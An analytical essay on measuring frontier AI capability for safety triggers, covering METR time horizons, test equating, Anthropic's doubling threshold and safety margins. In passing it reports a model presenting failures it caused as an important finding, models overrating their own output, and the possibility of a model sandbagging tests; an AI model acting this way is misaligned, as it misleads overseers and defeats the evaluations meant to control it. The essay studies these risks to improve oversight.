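However, changing only a problem's surface details does not guarantee equal difficulty. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated many versions of each. Models' scores varied noticeably between sets that differed only in names and numbers, and adding one irrelevant sentence to each problem cut accuracy by as much as 65%. Developers can also build similar generators to produce problems for reinforcement learning, so a model may master a template without having seen any question in the test.

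AI models can write less formulaic tests, and they do it well when the quality of a question is easy to judge. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write 154 sets of questions about models' tendencies, such as repeating a user's opinions back to them. Human reviewers agreed with 90 to 100% of the answer labels.

Designing a good test of an advanced ability is harder. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the proposals and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People therefore still have to design the most valuable tests, although models can help produce variations on them.

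### Task length in human working time

METR's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Unlike a percentage score, it has no maximum. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If nobody finishes a task, or nobody tries, a researcher estimates its length.

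METR (2026) then fits a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The same curve gives the horizon at higher reliability. At 80% it is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of only about 1 hour and 11 minutes. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

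In practice, the scale works only while some tasks are still too hard for the models. By early 2026 METR had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is this wide because Opus 4.6 reliably failed too few tasks for METR to locate the limit of its ability.

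With so few hard tasks, the choice of statistical method matters more. According to METR, if Opus 4.6 had done better on short tasks and solved every one under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could then fall more steeply. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the estimate to 7 hours and 11 minutes. If a safety framework had required safeguards at a horizon of eight hours, Opus 4.6 would have crossed that line on the full set of tasks but not on the private ones alone.

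The human completion times are another source of error. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks on the list are probably overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. But ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves, which a fixed threshold depends on.

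Comparing models directly with METR's testers can greatly magnify these errors. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* estimates the task length at which people start to do better than the model. The figure in its title is over 800,000 years, but the estimate for Opus 4.5 would drop to 36 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks.

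Equal multiples of human time also don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A tenfold safety margin could be wide or narrow depending on where it begins.

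On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still carried new results after models outgrew the tasks, but a trigger set above 16 hours could not have worked until METR had written longer tasks. In November METR released a replacement with more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, for which it had to estimate human completion times. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their report on it *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which suggests that the difficulty remains. Models were still weaker at tasks that require judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, which they did worse than people.

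Other groups have had the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, measures what the model can do without written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra had nearly saturated the tasks, and its estimated time horizon ranges from 8 minutes to an hour. *WeirdML Time Horizons* avoids the expense of human testers by having a language model estimate how long a typical AI researcher would take. That makes a longer scale much cheaper to build, but nobody has timed a person on the tasks, so its time horizons are not comparable with METR's.

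It is also unclear how well a horizon on tidy, automatically scored tasks carries over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the leading capability index score to extrapolate METR's trend to September 2026 and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal research tasks, which works out to about 12 minutes. Some of the gap may come from internal tasks that were impossible to complete as set, and METR did not measure the 26.7-hour horizon. Even so, a gap this large makes it unwise to treat a threshold in hours as a literal measure of what a model can do in a company.

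### Contests and professional standards

Contests between models have no maximum score because a better model can always beat the current best. Chatbot Arena, a public website, shows people answers from two anonymous models and asks which they prefer. The results feed a rating system like the one in chess, where a model with rating R_A beats one with rating R_B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

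A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means winning 91%.

Ratings show only how models compare with each other. If attacking and defending models both improve in a hacking contest, their ratings may not change, even though the attackers could now break into ordinary systems that have no AI defending them. Evaluators could fix the scale by keeping a series of frozen models as permanent opponents, each strong enough to challenge the next generation. A single opponent wouldn't be enough, because a model rated 800 points above it wins 99% of the time, and the contest has then saturated like any other test.

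Developers can also enter several versions of a model and publish only the best result. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. If the variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest of the 27 ratings would be about 20 points too high by chance.

Evaluators can hold models to the standard of a competent professional instead of ranking them against each other. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. Staff judged the models by the criteria they would apply to a colleague, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

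The failures would be hard to catch with an automatic marking scheme. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Hong and colleagues also warn that a score of 65% does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the remaining criteria may be the hardest.

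Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its capability index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the staff work, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Difficult, realistic tasks could therefore still distinguish between models with similar index scores.

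Work like this is closer than a mathematics benchmark to the capability that a trigger on automated AI research is meant to detect. But it covers only a handful of tasks at one organisation, and people have to mark every answer. Models could not do the marking because they rated their own output above better human work. The scale also ends at the employee standard, so it can detect when a model could replace a researcher but not compare models that are better than one.

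### Keeping the scale constant

Epoch AI had already removed one task from its test by October, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt. Removing such a task keeps the test focused on what models cannot do, but it also lowers their scores. Suppose a model averages 65% on five tasks and scores 100% on a sixth, for an overall average of 71%. If a trigger were set at 70%, deleting the sixth task would bring the model back below it.

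Examination boards solve this problem with equating, which converts scores on different editions of a test to a common scale. They usually rely on anchor items, questions that appear in both editions and whose difficulties are already known on the official scale. The board calculates these difficulties again from the new edition's results, on a provisional scale, and then finds the conversion to the official scale that makes the two sets match.

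| Anchor item | Official difficulty | Provisional difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | −1.0 |
| B | 148 | 0.6 |
| C | 152 | 1.4 |
| D | 160 | 3.0 |
| Average | 150 | 1.0 |

The official difficulties are spread five times as widely as the provisional ones, so one provisional unit equals five official points. Matching the averages then gives

official value = 145 + 5 × provisional value.

A new model with a provisional ability of 2.6 has an official ability of 158, just under a threshold of 160. The same conversion works for all the other questions in the new edition, so the board can drop the old questions that are not anchors.

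Now suppose that the answer to item D has leaked. New models solve it more often, and its provisional difficulty drops to 1.0, which lowers the average difficulty of the four anchors to 0.5. If the board keeps the factor of five, it now adds 147.5 instead of 145, and the same model scores 160.5 and sets off the trigger. One leaked anchor has raised every new model's score by 2.5 points, about two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. If an anchor instead becomes harder, for instance because a task depends on a website that no longer exists, the board underestimates new models, and the trigger may miss a dangerous one. Boards therefore look for anchors whose difficulty has changed relative to the others, which requires many more than four anchors.

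Schools can reuse anchors for years because one year's pupils are about as able as the next year's. AI models improve too quickly for that, so evaluators have to replace their anchors constantly. With a slope of 0.2 and progress of 14 points a year, an anchor that the best model solves half the time today will be solved 94% of the time by the best model in a year, and will provide about a fifth as much information.

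Evaluators can instead use old models as anchors by running them on the new edition of a test. METR (2026) did this in January when it expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 hardly changed, at about 196 days, but for models since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131. The two estimates are compatible, since the older one had an interval of 129 to 211 days. But a doubling time of 165 days implies that horizons grow 4.6-fold a year, while 131 days implies almost sevenfold growth. The models were the same, so the difference came from the choice of tasks.

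Anchor models work only while evaluators can still run them. Open-weight models remain available to anyone who saved a copy, but companies retire closed ones. A regulator that relies on this method should require developers to preserve a few anchor models and keep them accessible to evaluators.

### How linking errors accumulate

Each conversion from one edition to the next adds some error. Suppose that an anchor's difficulty shifts at random between editions, with a standard deviation of 4 points. With 16 anchors, the error in the link is about 4/√16, or 1 point. If each new edition is linked only to the one before, and the errors are independent, the total error after k links is

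s × √k

where s is the error of one link. With a new edition every four months, there are 12 links in four years. The standard error grows to about 3.5 points and the 95% interval to almost 7 points on either side, equal to six months of frontier progress.

Systematic errors grow faster because they do not cancel out. If leaks raise the scale by half a point per edition, the total after 12 editions is 6 points. Nobody would notice the change from one edition to the next, but models would set off the trigger five months too early. If harder-to-use anchors lowered the scale by the same amount, the trigger would go off five months too late.

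Evaluators can slow this by linking each edition to several older ones, or by keeping a secret set of anchors used only once a year. But they can't link new editions directly to an early one once new models solve all of its questions. PISA, the OECD's international test of schoolchildren, publishes the estimated linking error alongside its comparisons over time. Evaluators should do the same for an AI test used as a trigger, and the margin below the dangerous level would have to include that error.

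### Cost, secrecy and control

New tasks get more expensive as models improve, because they have to be longer. At $100 an hour, having three people attempt a 30-hour task costs $9,000. Having three people attempt each of 50 100-hour tasks would cost $1.5 million, before counting failed attempts or the work of writing the tasks. If horizons double every 131 days, the tasks needed to stay ahead become almost seven times as long, and as expensive to time, each year. Estimating the times instead of measuring them saves money but makes the scale less accurate for the strongest models. Running the test costs little by comparison. METR's procedure involves about 1,000 runs per model and takes one or two weeks, much of it spent on repairs and checking for cheating.

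Secret questions stay useful longer than public ones, but every test of a closed model sends them to computers that the developer or its cloud provider controls. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, and when it tests open-weight models it looks for a provider that promises not to retain data. Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding faulty questions. A reasonable compromise is to publish questions when they are retired, so that critics can check the old scores while current questions stay secret. Retired questions about biological weapons would have to go to a few vetted experts instead.

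Changing a test can change which models trip the trigger, even if the threshold stays the same. Honest corrections can do this as well as manipulation. In March 2026, METR fixed a statistical mistake, and recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. An independent body that holds the tests should therefore also control changes to questions, anchors and scoring methods. Before each change takes effect, the body should rerun the reference models and publish how the change affects their results. The old edition should stay in force until then, so that a developer can't release a model while no valid test exists.

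## Triggers on the speed of progress

An index with a stable scale shows how fast models are improving as well as how capable they are, so a developer can tie safeguards to the pace of progress instead of to a particular score. This kind of trigger is mainly meant to guard against AI systems taking over so much AI research that each model speeds up work on the next. People would then have less and less time to test models and prepare safeguards. Anthropic has the best-known trigger of this kind and announced in November 2026 that the trigger had been met.

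### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic first set the threshold in October 2024. *anthropic rewrote its rsp* quotes the original wording, which covered AI that could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". The test was whether the effective compute of the world's most capable model rose as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic put the average at about 35-fold a year, so meeting the test required roughly a thousandfold rise in one year.

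Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped effective compute and referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessments, summarises the two ways that version 3.1 gave to meet the threshold. Either a model could replace the company's whole research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or automated research could dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

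Anthropic revised the threshold again before publishing its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. For the current threshold to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning that one year brings the progress that would take two years "at baseline". According to Zinner, the company compares the pace with what it would expect without significant AI help, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

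Whether progress has doubled depends on the baseline. Epoch AI's index gained 6 points a year before reasoning models and has gained 14 a year since, so progress has already more than doubled from the earlier rate. If the baseline is the more recent rate, the index would have to gain 28 points a year for progress to double.

### Two documents in November

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, went through three versions in two weeks. In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it admitted that this had happened before and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and removed a sentence saying that it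 had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. METR (2026) tested the model and reached a similar view. It found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

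Both documents can be right because pace describes a series of models rather than a single one, but this also makes it easy to clear each model separately. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to the decision about Mythos 5.2, pointing out that METR had estimated a near doubling only days earlier. Assessing the company's overall pace separately from any model's system card would avoid this problem.

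Anthropic had been close to the threshold since the summer. In August, it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the private version of that report Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. From the private figures, METR calculated a factor of 1.97, which no available measurement can distinguish from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

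Anthropic's policy sets out measures to take at the threshold, none of which slows AI research. The company would record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, and internal tests that find more jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met the testing goal for its biological weapons classifiers on 6 October, a month before the determination.

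At the end of November, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said that no incident had prompted it. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

### Estimating a change in slope

To detect an acceleration, Anthropic fits two connected straight lines to its index scores over time, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, another page from the same set of notes, explains. The equation is

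score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t₀)

where t₀ is the date at which the slope changes. The slope is b before that date and b + c after it, so the slope ratio is (b + c) / b. A ratio of 2 means that the pace has doubled.

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and applied this approach to the company's internal index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. This might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

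The result also depends on unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), notes that the public scores alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in slope. Adding internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the single-jump explanation untenable.

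A one-time jump and a lasting change in the pace of progress are hard to tell apart at first. If a developer normally gains 14 points a year, six months at double that pace puts it 7 points above its old trend, and so does a single 7-point jump. After a year, the gap is 14 points if the pace doubled, but still 7 points if there was only a jump.

### How noise delays detection

Suppose a developer's pace suddenly doubles from 14 to 28 points a year. It finishes a model every two months, and each score misses the trend by a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, about the uncertainty in Epoch AI's score for Claude Fable 5. Even if evaluators know the old trend exactly and know when the change happened, the standard error of the extra slope is

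2 / √(t₁² + t₂² + … + tₖ²)

where t₁ to tₖ are the times, in years since the change, at which the k new models appeared. Dividing by 14 gives the standard error of the slope ratio.

| Months since the change | New models | Typical 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 to 3.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.2 to 2.8 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| 8 | 4 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| 12 | 6 | 1.8 to 2.2 |

The evaluators typically need four months to show that the pace has risen at all, and six to show that it has risen by more than half. By then the developer has made as much progress as it would have made in a year at the old pace. If turning research into a finished model takes another three months, the research sped up nine months before anyone could be confident that it had.

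If the trigger required proof that the pace had doubled, it would almost never trip in this example, because the true ratio is exactly 2 and the interval nearly always extends below 2. Evaluators could instead trip the trigger whenever they cannot rule out a doubling. It would then trip much sooner, but if the pace had not changed, it would have a 79% chance of a false alarm after two months, 26% after four and 1% after six. This rule could reasonably prompt an investigation, but it would hardly justify a halt.

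Real estimates are less precise because evaluators must also estimate the old slope and the date of the change. Even with about a year of data after the change, METR's interval was almost four times as wide as the one in the last row.

Anthropic avoids this delay by letting expectations count, but expectations are harder to check. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on forecasts for future models from METR's *Independent Assessment*, along with most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Forecasts of this acceleration have also been poor. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast, less than three months old, had given the speed-up METR found a chance of under 4%.

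### The missing baseline

Even a perfect measurement of the slope would not show how much of the acceleration AI caused, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed in 2026 without AI, and the company was also adding computing power and staff throughout the period.

The company's judgement changed within months. In April 2026, it found that Claude Mythos Preview's gains were above the previous trend but attributed them to advances by human researchers, according to *Section 2*. By August it considered its models a key factor in keeping the faster trend going, though it still thought other factors explained most of the 2025 speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

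If the pace is 1.9 times the baseline and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, then AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the baseline, the same figure Lifland and colleagues reach. That is less than a doubling, but Anthropic's policy only requires AI to account for a substantial part of one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

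Cotra also explains why researchers must speed up by much more than the overall pace. If training compute normally supplies a share s of the growth in effective compute and keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve

(2 − s) / (1 − s)

times as fast to double the total. That is 2.5 times if s is a third and 3 times if it is a half. Better algorithms in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, the speed-up in algorithmic progress is the square root of the increase in labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra estimates that labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive. As easy discoveries run out, the figure today might be about 10. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

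On the same assumptions, a fourfold increase in researchers' productivity would double the pace of algorithmic progress but raise the overall pace only 1.5-fold if s is 0.5. Anthropic was therefore right to specify that its threshold refers to progress, not productivity.

Some of the speed-up may have come from easier research problems. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives the example of reinforcement learning, which brought faster gains without a matching increase in research effort. A speed-up of this kind provides little evidence about whether AI is improving AI, but it shortens the time available for safety work just as much as one caused by AI. A trigger that only requires more frequent testing could therefore apply whatever the cause, and a developer would not be able to avoid it by attributing the speed-up to its own staff.

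### Measuring AI's share of the work

Developers can also measure AI's role in research directly. In the May review that faulted Anthropic's staff survey, METR (2026) also recommended that the company report more leading indicators, which would change before index scores do.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces three measures: how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee the work of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic has also charted how the share of research tasks at different levels of automation has changed. Lifland and colleagues extended the trend and found that by late 2027, AI might do research well enough for a company to prefer it to the best human team.

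A larger share of work does not translate directly into speed. If AI makes a fraction f of the work k times as fast and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

times as fast. With k = 10, automating 80% of the work makes it 3.6 times as fast, and automating 95% makes it 6.9 times as fast. A trigger on AI's share would need to distinguish between shares close to 100%, where a small error matters most. It would also need a stable definition of a task, since developers could raise the share simply by giving AI thousands of minor jobs that nobody would otherwise have done.

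According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind also reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If the other 12% took no time and the rest took as long as before, coding would be only 1.14 times as fast. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

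A month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed in between, since the company released several models that autumn. AI could also contribute a lot to each model without making progress faster than before. Without an updated slope or a common definition, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and a regulator couldn't base a trigger on either statement.

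### Saturation and steady danger

A doubling is possible at any level of capability, so a rate trigger does not become obsolete as models pass a particular score. But it depends on tests that can measure the latest models. If those tests saturate, scores rise more slowly even if models are improving faster, and the trigger may not fire.

A rate trigger is also more sensitive than a fixed line to the spacing of the scale. Suppose new, harder tests stretch the top of an index by 20%. A developer with a baseline of 14 points a year and a true pace of 24 would then appear to be progressing at about 29, more than double its baseline. METR's finding mostly concerns well-specified tasks, so it is unclear whether progress on work that needs judgement has accelerated as much.

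Developers that are catching up can cause false alarms. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell suddenly in 2026, possibly because of a backlog of research. That fall would have tripped a rate trigger on loss even if AI had contributed little to it.

The opposite error, in which the trigger fails to trip when it should, is more serious. Suppose compute normally supplies half the growth in effective compute, then stops growing because of a shortage or a legal cap. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress at the same time, the overall pace stays the same and the trigger does not trip, even though AI now drives most of the progress. Models can also become dangerous without any acceleration. At a constant 14 points a year, a model 28 points below the level at which it could help build a biological weapon reaches that level in two years, and its developer's slope ratio never rises above 1.

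## Combining triggers, setting margins and revising lines

A rate trigger misses dangerous models that arrive through steady progress, a compute line misses those trained efficiently, and a loss line misses those that become dangerous through reinforcement learning. Developers and regulators can cover some of these gaps by combining measures, but how well this works depends on how they combine them. They also have to decide how far below the dangerous level to set each line, what to do when a test stops working, and who may change the rules.

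### A trigger in three layers

A layered trigger uses simple measures to determine where more demanding ones are needed. It starts with a screen that determines who must test at all. Training compute suits this screen because, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains, regulators can see which companies are scaling up by tracking the chips and energy they use. But efficient developers can now build leading models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the screen needs other criteria too. It could cover any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, matches the benchmark scores of earlier frontier models, or had special training in biology or hacking.

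Developers then use a general measure to decide when to test. For example, a developer might have to run a full round of dangerous-capability evaluations whenever its best model's score on a capability index has risen 4 points since the last round, and at least every three months. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a 4-point gain takes about three and a half months, so the three-month deadline comes first. If the pace doubles, the gain takes about seven weeks, and the developer has to test before the deadline.

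The safeguards that apply depend on evaluations in each domain, because a general score doesn't measure what a model could do with a virus or a browser.

Suppose a start-up trains a coding model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model is under the compute line, but it matches the benchmark scores of early 2024, so the start-up must test it. The model does badly on the biology evaluations and well on the hacking ones. The start-up has to monitor for cyber misuse and restrict access to the riskiest functions, but it doesn't need classifiers for biological weapons.

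### Any one trips, or all must trip

Suppose a regulator screens models on compute and on benchmark scores, and flags any model that trips either screen. The compute screen misses 20% of dangerous models, the benchmark screen misses 30%, and each wrongly flags 10% of harmless models. If their errors are independent, the combined rule misses 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, of dangerous models. It also wrongly flags 19% of harmless models, because only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, pass both screens.

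If the rule instead trips only when both screens flag a model, it flags 1% of harmless models but misses 44% of dangerous ones (1 − 0.8 × 0.7). The table applies these rates to 200 new models, ten of them dangerous.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Compute screen alone | 2 of 10 | 19 of 190 |
| Benchmark screen alone | 3 of 10 | 19 of 190 |
| Any one trips | 0.6 of 10 | 36 of 190 |
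| All must trip | 4.4 of 10 | 2 of 190 |

The "any one trips" rule produces nine more false alarms than "all must trip" for each extra dangerous model it catches. Nine unnecessary rounds of testing are worth doing to find a model that could help someone build a weapon. But a regulator might reasonably ask for more than one kind of evidence before stopping a training run, because nine unnecessary halts may not be justified.

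Layers applied in sequence work like an "all must trip" rule, even if each layer trips easily by itself. A dangerous model gets safeguards only if the screen flags it for testing and the evaluations then catch it. If the screen catches 94% of dangerous models and the evaluations catch 90% of those, about 85% end up with safeguards. A third layer would lower that share further.

A regulator can find out what the screen misses by fully evaluating a random sample of the models below it. This gives only weak assurance unless the sample is large. If 20 models are all found harmless, up to 14% of the rest could still plausibly be dangerous. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 harmless results in a row.

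### Shared blind spots

The 6% figure assumes that the two screens' errors are independent. Suppose instead that both screens always miss 15% of dangerous models, such as small models trained on DNA sequences. If their other errors are independent, the combined rule misses 16% of dangerous models, hardly better than the 20% that the compute screen misses on its own. Adding screens that also miss these models could not bring the figure below 15%.

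Some of the measures in use share blind spots like this. Neither training compute nor pretraining loss seems to have changed much between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, so a regulator who had set lines on both would have had little warning of the newer model's abilities. Ivanov's results suggest that the gap between loss and ability keeps widening.

Two measures can also agree misleadingly because they share a flaw. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, warns that the 2024 acceleration in both the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon might come from a shared measurement artefact, because current models influence which benchmarks people write.

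The best second measure is therefore one that fails for different reasons, even if it is less accurate. An index catches efficient models that a compute line misses. A model that deliberately does badly on tests could defeat every evaluation at once, but a compute line would still work, so at least one trigger should use a quantity that the model can't influence by its answers.

### How wide the safety margin should be

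A line also has to be low enough to catch a model before it becomes dangerous. Let D be the index score at which models become dangerous, and suppose a new model scores just below the line. Its true score could be higher by the measurement error m. Better prompts and tools could add the elicitation gap e. If progress continues at g points a year, the developer's next models will gain another g × T points before the next test, T years later. To keep all of this below D, the line has to be at

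D − (g × T + e + m).

The part in brackets is the safety margin. With g at 14 points a year and a test every three months, growth between tests adds 3.5 points. For the elicitation gap, we can use the 4.4 points that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained from a reasoning budget. For measurement error, we can use the 3.3 points between Claude Fable 5's central score and the top of its interval. The margin is then 11.2 points, so if models became dangerous at 175, the line would be at about 164.

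Some models' scores are less certain. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with an interval that reaches 158.4. Using that uncertainty instead would widen the margin to 12.3 points.

If growth doubles to 28 points a year, the margin has to rise to 14.7 points. A developer that keeps the old margin must instead test twice as often, about every six weeks. That may not be feasible for trials with human participants, because recruiting people and running the trials takes longer than running automated tests.

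The margin has to cover the interval between tests, the time evaluators need to reach a conclusion, and the time engineers need to build safeguards. The table shows the margin with and without three months for the evaluators' and engineers' work. Tripled growth is near the top of the range that Mowshowitz quotes from METR's study of Anthropic, about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

| Growth per year | Margin with tests every three months | Margin with three more months to respond |
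|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| 28 points | 14.7 | 21.7 |
| 42 points | 18.2 | 28.7 |

Evaluators should add the full elicitation gap to the measurement error, which gives 7.7 points, because weak elicitation always makes a model look less capable than it is. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares would give 5.5 points, but that would be right only if both were random.

The formula also assumes smooth growth. The step from GPT-4o to o1 added 15.5 points on Anthropic's index, more than the 11.2-point margin, so major changes to training need their own tests, regardless of the regular testing schedule.

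Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* applies a margin to the speed of research. It treats AI that could triple the pace of a laboratory's software progress as dangerous, and AI that could double it as the warning sign. The essay notes that a sudden acceleration would leave little time between the two. If the pace of progress doubles every year, it rises from twice to three times the original pace in seven months. Forethought's example of a doubling is three years of progress in 18 months, so a laboratory that waited for 18 months of evidence might already be past the danger line.

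### When a test stops giving an answer

Once models saturate a test, a developer can't use it to show that they are below the line, so a framework has to specify in advance what happens then. If safeguards apply only after someone proves that a model has crossed the line, a developer with no working test doesn't have to apply them. The developer does have to apply them if the model is presumed to have crossed the line until the developer can rule that out. Anthropic took this approach for Claude Opus 4, as did OpenAI for Astra.

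The presumption also gives developers a reason to improve their tests, because safeguards cost money and a better test might let them drop the safeguards. But some capabilities may be impossible to rule out for any strong model. Safeguards would then be permanent for all strong models, and the trigger would no longer separate the more dangerous models from the less dangerous ones. Developers would need a higher line with its own test, and until they had one they would have to use judgement to decide how strong the safeguards should be.

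An expiry date would prevent developers from relying on an old result. The margin formula gives a way to set the date. If a developer's best model scores S, the rule-out covers its successors for

(D − S − e − m) / g

years. With a score of 155, a dangerous level of 175 and the error terms used above, that is about ten and a half months at the current pace and a little over five if growth doubles. Evaluators should recalculate the date whenever their estimate of g changes.

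For a released model whose weights stay the same, a rule-out's expiry date depends on how quickly people find better ways to use the model. Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6 asked about tools that might appear within three months, so its answers were valid for three months at most. If a rule-out expires before the developer repeats the test, the presumption applies again.

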